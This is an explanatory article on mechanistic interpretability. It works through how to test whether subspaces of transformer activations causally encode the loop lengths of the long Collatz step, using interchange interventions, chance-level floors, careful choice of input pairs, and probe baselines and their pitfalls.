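# Testing whether low-dimensional subspaces of transformer activations causally encode algorithmic variables

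## What it means for a subspace to encode a loop length

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or digits, and produces another sequence. Today's language models are transformers, and much smaller transformers can learn arithmetic from examples alone. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that define its computation, until its outputs match the examples. Working out what procedure the network has learned is called mechanistic interpretability. A recurring idea in this field is that a trained network may store a single quantity from its procedure in a small part of its internal state, as a program stores a counter in a variable. A loop length, the number of times a procedure repeats some step, is an appealing quantity to look for because it can change the answer completely without appearing in the input or output.

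### Activations, directions and subspaces

As a transformer processes an input, it computes a vector, called an activation, at every layer and token position. Most information moves through the residual stream, the running activation at a token position to which each block adds its output. Attention blocks bring in information from other positions, and MLP blocks transform what is already at a position. Later blocks read the same running sum, so what an early block adds stays available until a later block cancels it.

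An activation of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction in that space can combine several of those numbers. For example, take a three-number activation a = (3, 1, 2) and the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. The dot product, 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6, measures how far a extends along u. Multiplying u by 2.6 gives the projection of a onto u, (1.56, 2.08, 0). The remainder, (1.44, −1.08, 2), has no component along u. An experimenter can change the activation only along u by replacing 2.6 with 5 and adding the remainder back to 5u = (3, 4, 0), which gives (4.44, 2.92, 2).

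A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few chosen directions. Together, u and v = (0, 0, 1) span a plane, in which a has the coordinates 2.6 and 2. In general, if the columns of a matrix U are r perpendicular directions of length 1, then Uᵀa gives the r coordinates of a and UUᵀa is its projection onto the subspace. "Low-dimensional" means that r is small compared with the full width, for example 4 out of 512.

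Searching for a single direction could miss how a model encodes loop length, because lengths of 1, 2 and 3 need not sit at evenly spaced points along a line. Work on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online outlet for interpretability research, describes a model that counts the characters in a line of text. Its counts lie along a strongly bent curve inside a low-dimensional subspace, so one coordinate would miss most of the curve.

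### Decodable is not the same as used

A loop length is an algorithmic variable, a discrete intermediate quantity in a step-by-step procedure. Claims that a transformer "has" such a variable often fail to distinguish whether the model solves the task, whether the variable can be read from its activations, and whether the model uses that information to produce its answer.

Researchers usually test whether a variable can be read from activations by training a probe, a simple classifier or regression, on frozen activations. If the probe predicts the variable, the variable is decodable. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing was most popular between 2016 and 2019, and they urge caution about what to conclude from the presence of information in a network.

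The answers can differ completely. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to take a number N, a base B and a position D, and report the coefficient of B^D when N is written in base B. The textbook method is to compute N/B^D, round down, and take the remainder modulo B. The models answered 99.83% of held-out questions correctly. Probes at the token position holding D recovered the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be perfect), although probes could already recover much of it before any training. On this evidence alone, it looks plausible that the models use the textbook method.

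Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from that token with what they would have read on a different question. If the quotient were travelling along this route, a different N or B should have changed the answer, but the models kept the original answer every time. When the two questions differed only in D, the answer switched to that of the other question in 99.84% of cases. The route therefore carried the digit position, and the output positions did not read the quotient through it, even though the quotient could be decoded from the token. The experiment covers only this route, and Darade and Thorat did not fully analyze the computation at the output positions. However, a broader search for the necessary connections found that N, B and D travelled mostly separately until late in the computation.

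*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar split in small models that track nested brackets. Blocking attention to the innermost open bracket cut accuracy on long-distance cases by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The stronger claim, that a subspace causally encodes a variable, is therefore the one worth testing. It means that setting the subspace's contents to match a new value of the variable changes the output as the algorithm predicts for that value.

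### The long Collatz step

A Collatz sequence starts with any positive whole number. Each even number n is followed by n/2, and each odd number n by (3n + 1)/2. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained transformers on the long Collatz step, which maps an odd number to a later odd number in its sequence.

Write n = 2^k·m − 1 with m odd. This is always possible, because n + 1 is even. One application of (3n + 1)/2 gives 2^(k−1)·3m − 1, so a factor of 2 has turned into a factor of 3. The result stays odd as long as a factor of 2 remains. The odd rule thus applies exactly k times and arrives at 3^k·m − 1, an even number called the apex. From the apex one halves until the number is odd again, k′ times in all. The answer is

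κ(n) = (3^k·m − 1) / 2^(k′).

For n = 37, n + 1 = 38 = 2·19, so k = 1 and m = 19. One application of the odd rule gives the apex, 56. Three halvings then give 28, 14 and 7, so k′ = 3 and the answer is 7. For n = 11, n + 1 = 12 = 4·3, so k = 2. Two applications of the odd rule give 17 and then the apex, 26. One halving gives the answer, 13, so k′ = 1.

A programmer would write this as two loops, the first of length k and the second of length k′. The number of consecutive 1s at the right-hand end of n's binary form is k. It is much less obvious that n also determines k′, but Charton and Narayanan prove that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits of n determine both lengths. For example, 37 is 100101 in binary, and every number ending in 00101 has k = 1 and k′ = 3. Among odd numbers, the pair (k, k′) occurs with frequency 1/2^(k+k′), so a quarter of them have k = k′ = 1 and long loops are rare.

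### Fifty-six models, one order of learning

Charton and Narayanan trained one model for each number base from 2 to 57. Each model has a four-layer encoder, which reads the digits of n, and a one-layer decoder, which writes the digits of κ(n) one at a time while attending to the encoder's activations. Both have 512-dimensional activations. Training used about 300 million random pairs of n and κ(n), with n odd and at most 10^12. The pairs contained neither k nor k′.

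Accuracy on 100,000 fresh numbers ran from 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32 down to 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. More telling than the spread is how the scores bunch. Accuracy rose in jumps, through the same levels in every base, and many odd-base models stopped at one of them. At each level a model was almost always right on inputs with certain binary endings and almost always wrong on the rest. Those endings are the (k, k′) classes:

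| Accuracy level | Pairs (k, k′) added | Binary endings added | Bases that finished near this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | (1, 1) | 001 | 3 |
| 37.5% | (2, 1) | 1011 | 11 |
| 56% | (1, 2), (3, 1) | 1101, 00111 | 5, 13, 19, 29 |
| 72% | (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 00101, 10011, 101111 | 21, 27, 31, 51 |

The percentages are the summed frequencies of the classes. The order roughly follows k + k′, so common classes come first, and frequency alone might explain the order. When Charton and Narayanan evened out the distribution of k in training, odd-base models learned almost nothing (base 27 fell from about 71% to 1.1%), so the skewed distribution seems to help these models start learning at all.

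### Power-of-two errors

In base 27, about 88% of the wrong answers were even. This is strange because every κ(n) is odd, and a model that picked parity at random would give an even number half the time.

In about three quarters of the base-27 errors, the model's answer is the correct one multiplied by exactly 2, 4, 8 or another small power of two, as happens when the arithmetic is right but the halving stops too early. The base-27 model handles k′ up to 3 when k = 1, up to 2 when k = 2, and only k′ = 1 when k = 3 or 4. In the power-of-two errors, the input needs more halvings than that, and the output matches what the largest k′ the model handles for that k would give.

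For n = 213, the apex is 320 and six halvings give 5, so k = 1 and k′ = 6. Stopping after three halvings gives 40, which is eight times the right answer. *Mathematical Discovery*, a set of talk slides by Charton, gives the same eightfold error for this class in base 27. The 40 illustrates the rule and is not a recorded output, since numbers as small as 213 hardly ever occurred in training. Correct answers and power-of-two errors together make up 93% of the base-27 model's output.

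The same pattern appears in even bases, but it is harder to see. In an even base, the last digit determines whether a number is odd, and the models had learned to end on an odd digit. In base 26, the typical wrong answer differs from a power of two times κ(n) by a small odd number, which keeps the output odd.

When k itself is too large for the model, the output usually matches the formula with the largest k the model handles and k′ = 1. In base 26, the largest k it handles is 6. Of 1,473 errors with k > 6 that were near neither the right answer nor the right answer multiplied by a power of two, 82% fit the formula with k = 6 and k′ = 1, allowing for a dropped final digit. Charton and Narayanan report that, across all their models, more than 90% of failures had correct arithmetic but wrong loop lengths.

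The best models fit this account less well. The base-24 model made only 243 errors, concentrated at large k, and most of its wrong answers were within 1% of the correct one, with the first and last digits right and the middle ones wrong. An off-by-one loop count would cause a much larger error. Base 27 is therefore better for studying a loop-length variable that goes wrong in an interpretable way.

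### From the errors to the inside of the model

The base-27 errors look like those of a program that does its arithmetic correctly but has a counter that sticks. The learning curves give the same impression. Once a model starts getting a new (k, k′) class right, it gets nearly every number in the class right, as if it already had a general formula and lacked only the value to plug in.

Charton and Narayanan also trained the same architecture to output only k and k′. The models reached perfect accuracy in bases that are powers of two, but stalled at 25% in odd bases, where they answered k = k′ = 1 for every input. Charton and Narayanan suspect the training objective, since this constant answer gets at least one of the two numbers right three times out of four, which leaves little pressure to improve. So in base 27, a network trained only to output the loop lengths never learned to tell them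 apart, while a network trained to compute κ(n) came to treat seven classes differently as part of doing the arithmetic.

None of this establishes that the model stores k′, because two networks could both return 40 for 213 and improve in jumps even if only one of them stored it. Network A computes the apex, writes k′ into a few directions of the residual stream, and divides by 2^(k′) in a later block. Network B sorts inputs by their binary endings and runs a separately learned function for each class, without representing the number of halvings anywhere. If B does not yet distinguish an ending, it uses the function for a broader class.

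Charton and Narayanan's account fits B at least as well as A. They describe models that learn a collection of functions, one for each pair, and that split the inputs one binary digit at a time. At the 56% level, for instance, the model assigns k = 1 and k′ = 2 to all inputs ending in 101. At the next level, it separates 0101 from 1101 and moves inputs ending in 0101 to k′ = 3. Such coarse classification would produce power-of-two errors even without a counter.

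A model's behaviour also doesn't show where it computes the loop lengths. A number below 10^12 takes up to nine digits in base 27, so the encoder alone has nine positions at each of four layers where this could happen, and the decoder might do it instead. Decoding k′ from an activation would be only weak evidence that the model computes it there, because k′ is a function of n and any activation that preserves n contains k′ in some form. In base 32, the last digit of n holds five binary digits, which are enough to give both lengths whenever k + k′ is at most 4. In base 27, the last digit is not enough. For example, 37 and 91 end in the same digit, but k is 1 for 37 and 2 for 91, so a model has to combine digits to tell them apart.

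An interchange intervention could separate the hypotheses by running the model on 37, where k′ = 3, and overwriting only the candidate subspace with its contents from a run on 11, where k′ = 1. If the subspace encodes k′ and nothing else, the output should be 56/2 = 28. If it holds a label for the whole class, the edit also sets k to 2, and the formula gives 42.25, which is not a whole number. If the model doesn't use what the subspace holds, the output stays at 7.

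Charton and Narayanan did not attempt this. They treated their models as "deterministic black boxes" and compared inputs with outputs. In slides for a later talk, Charton raised probing the encoder's internal representation as an open question ("Can we probe it?").

The closest follow-up, *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado, 2026), studies models that predict a single Collatz step, n/2 or 3n + 1. That task has no loops and so no k or k′, and the study erases only parity from the activations. In base 8, a classifier read n modulo 16 perfectly from the trained encoder, but also from an untrained one and from the raw digits. In the long Collatz step, the remainder modulo 16 fixes both loop lengths whenever k + k′ is at most 3, so a base-8 probe that recovered those pairs would not be evidence of what the model had learned. As of December 2026, no published study appears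 to have edited activations to change k or k′ in a model of the long step, and whether the base-27 model resembles network A or network B remains unknown.

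## Writing down the algorithm and choosing test inputs

Researchers need a prediction that an experiment could contradict to tell network A, which stores k′, from network B, which runs a separate function for each class of inputs. They get this prediction by writing the suspected algorithm as a causal graph. The graph's variables are the input, the output and any intermediate quantities. Researchers draw an arrow into each variable from the ones that determine it, and specify the rule for computing it.

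For the long Collatz step, one such graph has these rules:

1. k is the number of 1s at the right-hand end of n in binary.
2. The apex is a = (3/2)^k·(n + 1) − 1.
3. k′ is the number of 0s at the right-hand end of a in binary.
4. The output is a/2^(k′).

The graph also determines what should happen if someone forces a variable to a value it would not normally have. That value replaces the variable's rule, the variables downstream change accordingly, and the others keep their values. With the input 37, forcing k′ to 2 leaves k at 1 and the apex at 56, and changes the output from 7 to 56/4 = 14.

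Charton and Narayanan give two programs for κ(n). The one that fits this graph counts the zeros at the end of the apex, stores the count as k′, and halves the apex k′ times. The other halves the number until it is odd, so it never stores a count that an experimenter could overwrite.

### Interchange interventions

Nobody knows in advance which activation a network would use for "k′ = 2", so we take it from an input for which k′ is 2. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) builds a general method on this idea. The method matches each variable in a causal graph with a part of the network, swaps that part's contents between two inputs, and compares the result with the graph's prediction.

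Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that it first stores x + y in some component and then adds z. The base input, whose run the experimenter edits, is (1, 2, 3). The source input, which supplies the replacement, is (4, 5, 6). The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the component's activation, then runs it on the base and replaces the component's activation with the recorded one. If the hypothesis is right, the network should return (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. Its normal answers are 6 for the base and 15 for the source, so 12 would be hard to explain as a copy of either.

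This operation is an interchange intervention. The weights stay frozen, and everything after the edit runs as usual on the mixed state.

The 2021 paper applied the method to BERT, a language model that the researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The same group had begun this work a year earlier. According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), those first swaps showed that a BERT with about 90% test accuracy only partially represented the relation between matching phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread", and so followed the proposed algorithm only in part.

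Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the graph predicts. For a variable V, a component H and a set D of base–source pairs (b, s),

IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[ N(b; H ← H(s)) = G(b; V ← V(s)) ],

where N is the network, G is the graph, the arrow marks the overwritten part, and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If every base is its own source, the swap changes nothing and IIA is just the network's ordinary accuracy.

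Swapping a whole component is a weak test of whether it encodes a particular variable, because the swap also replaces everything else in the component. Replacing everything the base-27 encoder passes to the decoder, for example, would make the model give the source input's answer whether or not it stores k′ anywhere. The Collatz design below therefore swaps only a candidate subspace.

### When an algorithm is an abstraction of a network

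*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) later turned the method into a general theory. Each variable of the algorithm is matched with its own part of the network and a function that translates the activations there into a value of the variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if editing the network and translating the resulting state always gives the same values as making the corresponding edit in the algorithm. The algorithm can leave out any amount of the network's detail as long as this condition holds.

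Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call this agreement "the fundamental rule of abstraction". They note that the field has several closely related definitions of abstraction and no consensus on when to use each. One family of these definitions is based on interchange interventions.

Real networks rarely satisfy the condition perfectly, and IIA measures how nearly they do. But as Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) observe in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, the theory does not determine which swaps to test. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, and scored rival graphs at each of its 12 layers. In the early layers, swaps of x, y or z alone gave the predicted sums. By layer 11, only swaps of the total did. In the layers between, every graph with a partial sum, such as x + y, was partly right.

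One graph, which Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model, scored perfectly at every layer. Its only intermediate variable was the total x + y + z, so it required only that the swapped subspace carry whatever determined the answer. In the Collatz task, the trivial variable is κ(n), and a perfect score for it would not be evidence about loops.

An IIA of 70% could mean that the graph is mostly right for all inputs, or that it is exactly right for some and wrong for the rest. To find out which, they scored swaps among all 1,000 possible inputs and looked for large groups of inputs within which one graph held. The same analysis would make sense for the base-27 model, which might store k′ when k = 1 and do something else when k = 2.

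Muratore and Mathis (2026) also point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that IIA depends only on the output the graph predicts, not on the graph's internal structure. If two graphs predict the same output for every pair in the test set, they get the same IIA, even if their variables are very different. A high score can therefore favor one graph over another only if the test set includes pairs for which the two graphs predict different outputs.

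### The chance level

A swap between two inputs with the same k′ should change nothing, so an edit with no effect counts as correct. Among odd numbers, k′ equals b with probability 1/2^b, so two random odd numbers share k′ with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. If the experimenter keeps only inputs that the base-27 model handles, short loops are even more common and the probability rises to one half. An edit with no effect would then score an IIA of 50% on random pairs, so that score would not be evidence that the subspace encodes k′.

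The floor varies with the variable and the pairs, so it has to be measured. Muratore and Mathis swapped random subspaces in small language models on a public benchmark. Averaged over layers, these swaps produced the predicted output 33% of the time when the variable was the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, and 26% when it was the carry in an addition. The floor was between 7% and 19% when the variable was the answer's label. For the carry, swapping the whole activation in Gemma 2 2B scored 29%, hardly better than swapping a random subspace.

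### The Collatz swap

With 37 as the base input, the apex is 56, k′ = 3 and the answer is 7. The number 13 has k = 1, apex 20, k′ = 2 and answer 5, while 25 has k = 1, apex 38, k′ = 1 and answer 19. If a subspace holds k′, copying its contents from a run on 13 into the run on 37 should change the answer to 14, and copying them from a run on 25 should change it to 28.

Neither result would establish that the subspace holds k′, because both sources have the same k as the base. A subspace holding a label for the whole class (k, k′) would also give 14 and 28, as would one holding the total k + k′ if later layers subtract k from it. The last possibility is plausible because the models learn the classes roughly in order of k + k′.

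A source such as 11 resolves the ambiguity because it shares k′ = 1 with 25 but has a different k and binary ending. If the subspace holds k′, either source must give 28. The number 19, with k = 2, apex 44 and answer 11, serves the same purpose for k′ = 2.

| Effect of the edit on base 37 | Source 13 (k = 1, k′ = 2) | Source 25 (k = 1, k′ = 1) | Source 11 (k = 2, k′ = 1) | Source 19 (k = 2, k′ = 2) |
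|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets k′ | 14 | 28 | 28 | 14 |
| Sets k + k′ | 14 | 28 | 14 | 7 |
| Sets the class, so k and k′ | 14 | 28 | 42.25 | 21.125 |
| Copies everything from the source | 5 | 19 | 13 | 11 |
| Knocks the model back to k′ = 1 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Has no effect | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The fifth row covers the possibility that a trained model falls back on k′ = 1 whenever an edit scrambles its activations. Early in training, these models treat every input as if k = k′ = 1. If a trained model did fall back this way, a swap from 25 or 11 would appear to succeed with almost any subspace. Sources with k′ = 2 avoid this problem because a successful swap must give 14, while the fallback would give 28. Of the four sources, only 19 gives the k′ hypothesis a prediction that no other row shares.

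These numbers are small to keep the arithmetic readable. A real experiment would use numbers up to 10^12, as in training, with the same binary endings.

### Loops that can only get shorter

The swap does not work in the other direction. With 25 as the base and k′ = 3 from 37, the prediction is 38/8 = 4.75. The apex is always 2^(k′) times an odd number, so swapping in a larger k′ always leaves a fraction, and the model can only output whole numbers. It might output something close. When Charton and Narayanan's models underestimate k, the formula that fits their errors gives a number ending in .5, and the models output numbers near it. But an experimenter would then have to decide how close an output must be to count, which is a weaker test than requiring an exact match.

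Lowering k′ always gives an even whole number, because at least one factor of 2 remains. Correct answers are odd, so the predicted output can't match the correct answer for either the base input or the source input. The test also needs a model that can produce even outputs. In bases 24 and 32, every output that Charton and Narayanan recorded was odd. A swap could fail there even if k′ is in the subspace, because the model's learned rule about final digits might prevent an even output. The base-27 model doesn't have this problem, because it already gives even answers, as power-of-two errors, for a quarter of its inputs.

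Given these errors, the graph should describe the model's algorithm, including its cap on k′, rather than the correct one. If the base-27 model stores a loop length for 213, the value is presumably 3, where it stops halving, not the true 6. Copying that value into the run on 37 should then leave the answer at 7, whereas a graph of the correct algorithm would predict 56/64.

Muratore and Mathis found evidence for this approach using science questions. They fitted one subspace to a model's own answers and another to the correct answers. On 111 test pairs where the model had answered the source question wrongly, swapping the first subspace carried over the model's answer in 85.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the second.

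### Swapping k

The first loop is harder to test because k′ comes after k in the graph, so the experimenter would have to know how the model computes k′ to predict the effect of changing k. For example, take 11 as the base, with k = 2 and k′ = 1, and force k to 1. One application of the odd rule gives 17. If the model computes k′ from this result, no halvings are possible and the predicted output is 17. If it computes k′ from the last binary digits of n, k′ stays at 1 and the predicted output is 17/2 = 8.5.

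Charton and Narayanan also trained models to output only the apex, which removes the second loop. For these models, setting k = 1 on base input 11 gives only one prediction, 17 instead of the normal 26. Again, the loop can only get shorter, and the predicted output is odd, whereas a true apex is always even.

The base-13 apex model is unsuitable because it answers (3n + 1)/2 for almost all inputs, as if k were always 1, so it has no second value to swap. The base-21 model has two values, since it answers (3n + 1)/2 when k = 1 and (9n + 5)/4 otherwise, and it already produces odd numbers when k is 3 or more. The base-27 model's accuracy on the apex is 93.9%, which matches that of a model that handles k up to 4.

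### Choosing the pairs

The first requirement is that rival variables predict different outputs, which random pairs often fail to meet. The base-27 model handles seven classes, and only about 13% of random pairs of odd numbers have both numbers in those classes and a lower k′ in the source. In nearly half of these usable pairs, base and source share k, so a subspace holding the class label would reach an IIA of about 48% for k′. Pairs like 37 and 19, where k′ goes from 3 to 2 and k also differs, make up only about 3% of the usable pairs, so an experimenter has to construct them deliberately.

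*Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, contains a pair of inputs for which copying one variable should produce an answer that neither input gives by itself. The task is to judge whether an amount of money lies within a bracket. The base input is $1.50 with a bracket of $2.50 to $7.50, and the source input is $9.50 with a bracket of $3.50 to $8.50. The correct answer to both is "No", because the first amount is too low and the second is too high. Copying only the variable "above the lower bound" from source to base should change the base's answer to "Yes".

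*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) uses only input pairs whose predicted output differs from the model's original output. An edit with no effect therefore scores zero, but an edit that copies the source's whole answer may still score well.

A test also needs swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, scored separately. With 13 as the base and 19 as the source, k′ is 2 for both, so the answer should stay at 5 even though the two inputs differ in k and in every digit of the answer. Muratore and Mathis build such cases into their method. For instance, when the variable is a city's continent, swapping it should change the answer to a question about the continent but not the answer to a question about the language.

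The simplest control of this type uses the base as its own source. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) used this control to study spatial reasoning in a model that takes images and text. The self-swaps preserved the model's answer in all 128 trials, including the 16 where that answer was wrong. The real swaps produced the predicted answer in none of 384 trials. Because the self-swaps worked, a fault in the editing procedure is unlikely to explain this failure. The paper also warns against comparing raw hit counts between real and random sources when their target answers differ.

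Recording the wrong answers is also useful. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) sorts the outputs of edited runs on a task of finding the largest number, and one category is for hybrids that combine the first digit of one candidate answer with the last digit of another. In base 27, a long answer could similarly mix digits from two loop lengths. IIA alone would count that mix as a miss, the same as no effect.

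Finally, researchers have to hold some pairs back for testing, and a random split is not enough. The base-27 model allows only 14 combinations of base class and source class. Any sizeable random split puts all 14 on both sides, so a subspace that merely fits those combinations would pass. Leaving out a whole value is stricter. Researchers can fit the subspace on sources with k′ = 1 or 3, then test whether 13 and 19 turn 7 into 14. They can also leave out a combination, for example by fitting only on bases with k = 1 and testing on 19, where k′ = 1 should give 44/2 = 22.

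Muratore and Mathis found a failure that a random split can miss. They fitted subspaces for the position of the correct option using questions with one set of option labels, then froze the subspaces and changed the labels. When the base and source both had lowercase letters as labels, every swap worked. When only the source had digits, 92% to 96% of swaps worked, but when only the base had digits, 45% to 49% did, although the model answered 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly.

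## Reading the variable out with probes, and what that leaves open

An interchange intervention needs a candidate subspace, and the base-27 Collatz model has many places to look for one. Probes can narrow the search. Fitting a probe requires only recorded activations and labels, and the fitted weights provide candidate directions.

### Fitting a probe for k′

A researcher fixes one layer and one token position, runs the model on many thousands of numbers, and labels each recorded activation a with k′. As with the swaps, the labels should follow the model's behaviour, so 213 is labelled 3 even though the correct value is 6.

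A regression probe predicts w·a + c, with the weight vector w and the constant c fitted to minimize squared error. Its candidate subspace is the direction w. A classification probe has one weight vector per value, here w₁, w₂ and w₃, and picks the value with the highest score wⱼ·a + cⱼ. Adding the same vector to all three weight vectors doesn't change which score is highest, so only their differences matter, and the candidate subspace is the plane spanned by w₂ − w₁ and w₃ − w₁.

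Regression probes assume that the values lie in order and evenly spaced along some direction. Classification probes don't assume this, but they can't predict a value missing from their training labels. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that have one input vector for each number from 0 to 999, so the numbers held out for testing never appear as training labels. The researchers therefore gave the probe a fixed pattern for each number and fitted only the mapping between patterns and vectors. Patterns built from sine waves gave near-perfect accuracy in most of the models and did better than a straight line.

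A probe built around the wrong geometry can fail to recover information that the activations contain. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) used a probe that placed all the numbers below 2,000 around one circle, and recovered fewer than 1% of held-out numbers. Using a separate circle for each decimal digit, they recovered every digit of about 91% of the held-out numbers.

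The base-27 model handles only three values of k′, so holding out values of k may be more useful. A researcher could fit the probe on numbers with k = 1, where k′ can be 1, 2 or 3, and test it on numbers with k = 2. The probe would still work if all classes share one code for k′, but generally not if each (k, k′) class has its own unrelated code.

The number of distinct inputs also matters. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a probe used 4,096 dimensions to fit only 26 magnitudes. It reached an R² of 1.0 at every layer, so R² could not help in choosing a layer.

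### Why the weights may point the wrong way

Suppose two coordinates of an activation hold k′ + s and s, where s is an unrelated quantity. A probe can read k′ perfectly with the weights (1, −1), which subtract s. But when k′ rises by 1 and s stays the same, the activation moves along (1, 0). Raising the readout by 1 along the probe's direction means adding (0.5, −0.5), which also lowers s by 0.5.

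*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's weights a "filter" and the direction in which the activations move a "pattern". The difference between the mean activations for two values is a simple estimate of the pattern. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested directions ranging from the filter to the mean difference in three language models. They used each direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model by adding the direction to its activations. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was either the same as the best direction for detection or closer to the mean difference.

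Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, can go wrong more badly. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, break the activations into uncorrelated directions and show that the probe's weight on each one is

w = cov / (var + λ/n),

where cov is that direction's covariance with the target, var is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares sets λ to 0. A direction that barely varies then gets a huge weight if it correlates even slightly with the target, whether or not the model uses it. Ridge regression, which has a positive λ, limits this.

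Emneby and colleagues tested directions for people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B. They swapped the value along one direction between two people and measured the squared error in the decade the model then predicted. Swaps along the least-squares direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. Swaps along a ridge direction reduced it to 7.1, although the researchers had used swap results to choose the ridge penalty λ. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction on the outcomes of swaps, reached 6.4. The ridge direction was 26° from the DAS direction, and the least-squares direction was 85° from it.

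Good performance on held-out data does not reliably show that a probe has found a direction the model uses. In a small transformer, the least-squares probe did about ten times better than the ridge probe on held-out data, yet edits along the least-squares direction had almost no effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related mismatch in how language models judge statements true or false. Removing features that only the probe used disrupted the probe's readout but not the model's behaviour.

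### Three baselines for a high score

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this while probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. The control task assigned each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

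*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control rewards pure memorization, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Researchers can instead design the random labels around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives all activations at a position the same random label, because its probes might merely have been inferring an activation's position in the text.

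For the Collatz model, shuffling the labels of individual numbers would be too easy a control, because no probe can predict random labels for new numbers. A harder control assigns a random label to each of the seven (k, k′) classes the model handles. If the activations encode each class separately, as in network B, a probe should read these labels about as well as it reads k′. If they encode only k′, the probe should fail to distinguish classes that share k′ but have different labels.

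Another baseline is the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, because random weights already turn the input into many nonlinear features. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated inputs that depended on two hidden coordinates. An untrained network about 100 units wide was enough for a linear probe to recover both almost perfectly. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports the same problem in a model that designs molecules. Probes scored 0.586 for drug-likeness on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. (Untrained networks can even pass swap tests if the map from activations to variables is flexible enough.)

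The remaining baseline gives the probe the raw inputs. In base 32, the last digit alone usually gives k′, so a probe given only the digits would do very well. In base 27, every digit affects the last binary digits of n, and one digit alone carries almost no information about k′. A weighted sum of separate contributions from the digits should therefore do little better than always guessing the most common value, so a high score on the activations is more informative than in base 32.

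One can also fit a probe to the inputs and activations together to measure how much the activations add. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026), adding an untrained model's activations to features describing position in the text lowered the score by 0.053.

### Sums the model never computed

Suppose a model stores two quantities, a and b, so that one weight vector p reads a from the activation h and another, q, reads b. Then

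(p + q)·h = p·h + q·h = a + b.

If linear probes with weights p and q read a and b perfectly, then a probe with weights p + q reads a + b perfectly, even if the model never adds them. The same holds for a − b or any other weighted sum of a and b.

In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), linear probes on a single activation recovered how often a symbol had appeared, how often its inverse had appeared, and the difference between the two counts, all with at least 99% accuracy. The third result isn't evidence that the model subtracts, since the probe could compute the difference from the two counts. Similarly, in the Collatz model, any two of k, k′ and k + k′ determine the third, so a probe can't distinguish a model that stores k and k′ from one that stores k and the total.

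Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, developed tests for this problem using minimal pairs, prompts that differ in a single token. Merin made ten copies of a word problem that differed only in the last digit of one number, then subtracted their average activation from each to remove what they shared. A probe at the last token of the prompt could then read the digit with an average accuracy of at least 79% in each of four language models. A standard probe, which uses one prompt at a time, was 12% to 27% accurate, where chance is 10%, and never exceeded 52% even with 45,000 training questions. A number in an irrelevant sentence left a similar trace, as did a colour word. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent, and a successful one may be reading copies of the inputs.

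To check that the probe isn't just reading copies of the input digits, Merin compares it with a probe that sees only those digits. Both probes predict the remainder of a + b after division by 5, because the digits-only probe could get a + b itself by adding a contribution from a to one from b. Adding separate contributions can't reproduce the remainder, since raising b by 1 can turn a remainder of 3 into 4 or a remainder of 4 into 0, depending on a. If the original probe beats the digits-only probe, the model has combined a and b somehow, though not necessarily by adding them.

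Merin then changes the operation, so that someone "gave her B more stickers" in one version of a problem and "took B of her stickers" in the other. If the model computes the intermediate result, a + b should account for more of the variation in the activations than a − b in the first version, and less in the second. A generic mixture of the two numbers would favour the same combination in both. Merin set the passing threshold using 420 simulated mixtures, none of which reached it. An earlier version of the test compared probe accuracies and failed on a case with a known answer, because probes could read even random functions of the two numbers 99% to 100% of the time.

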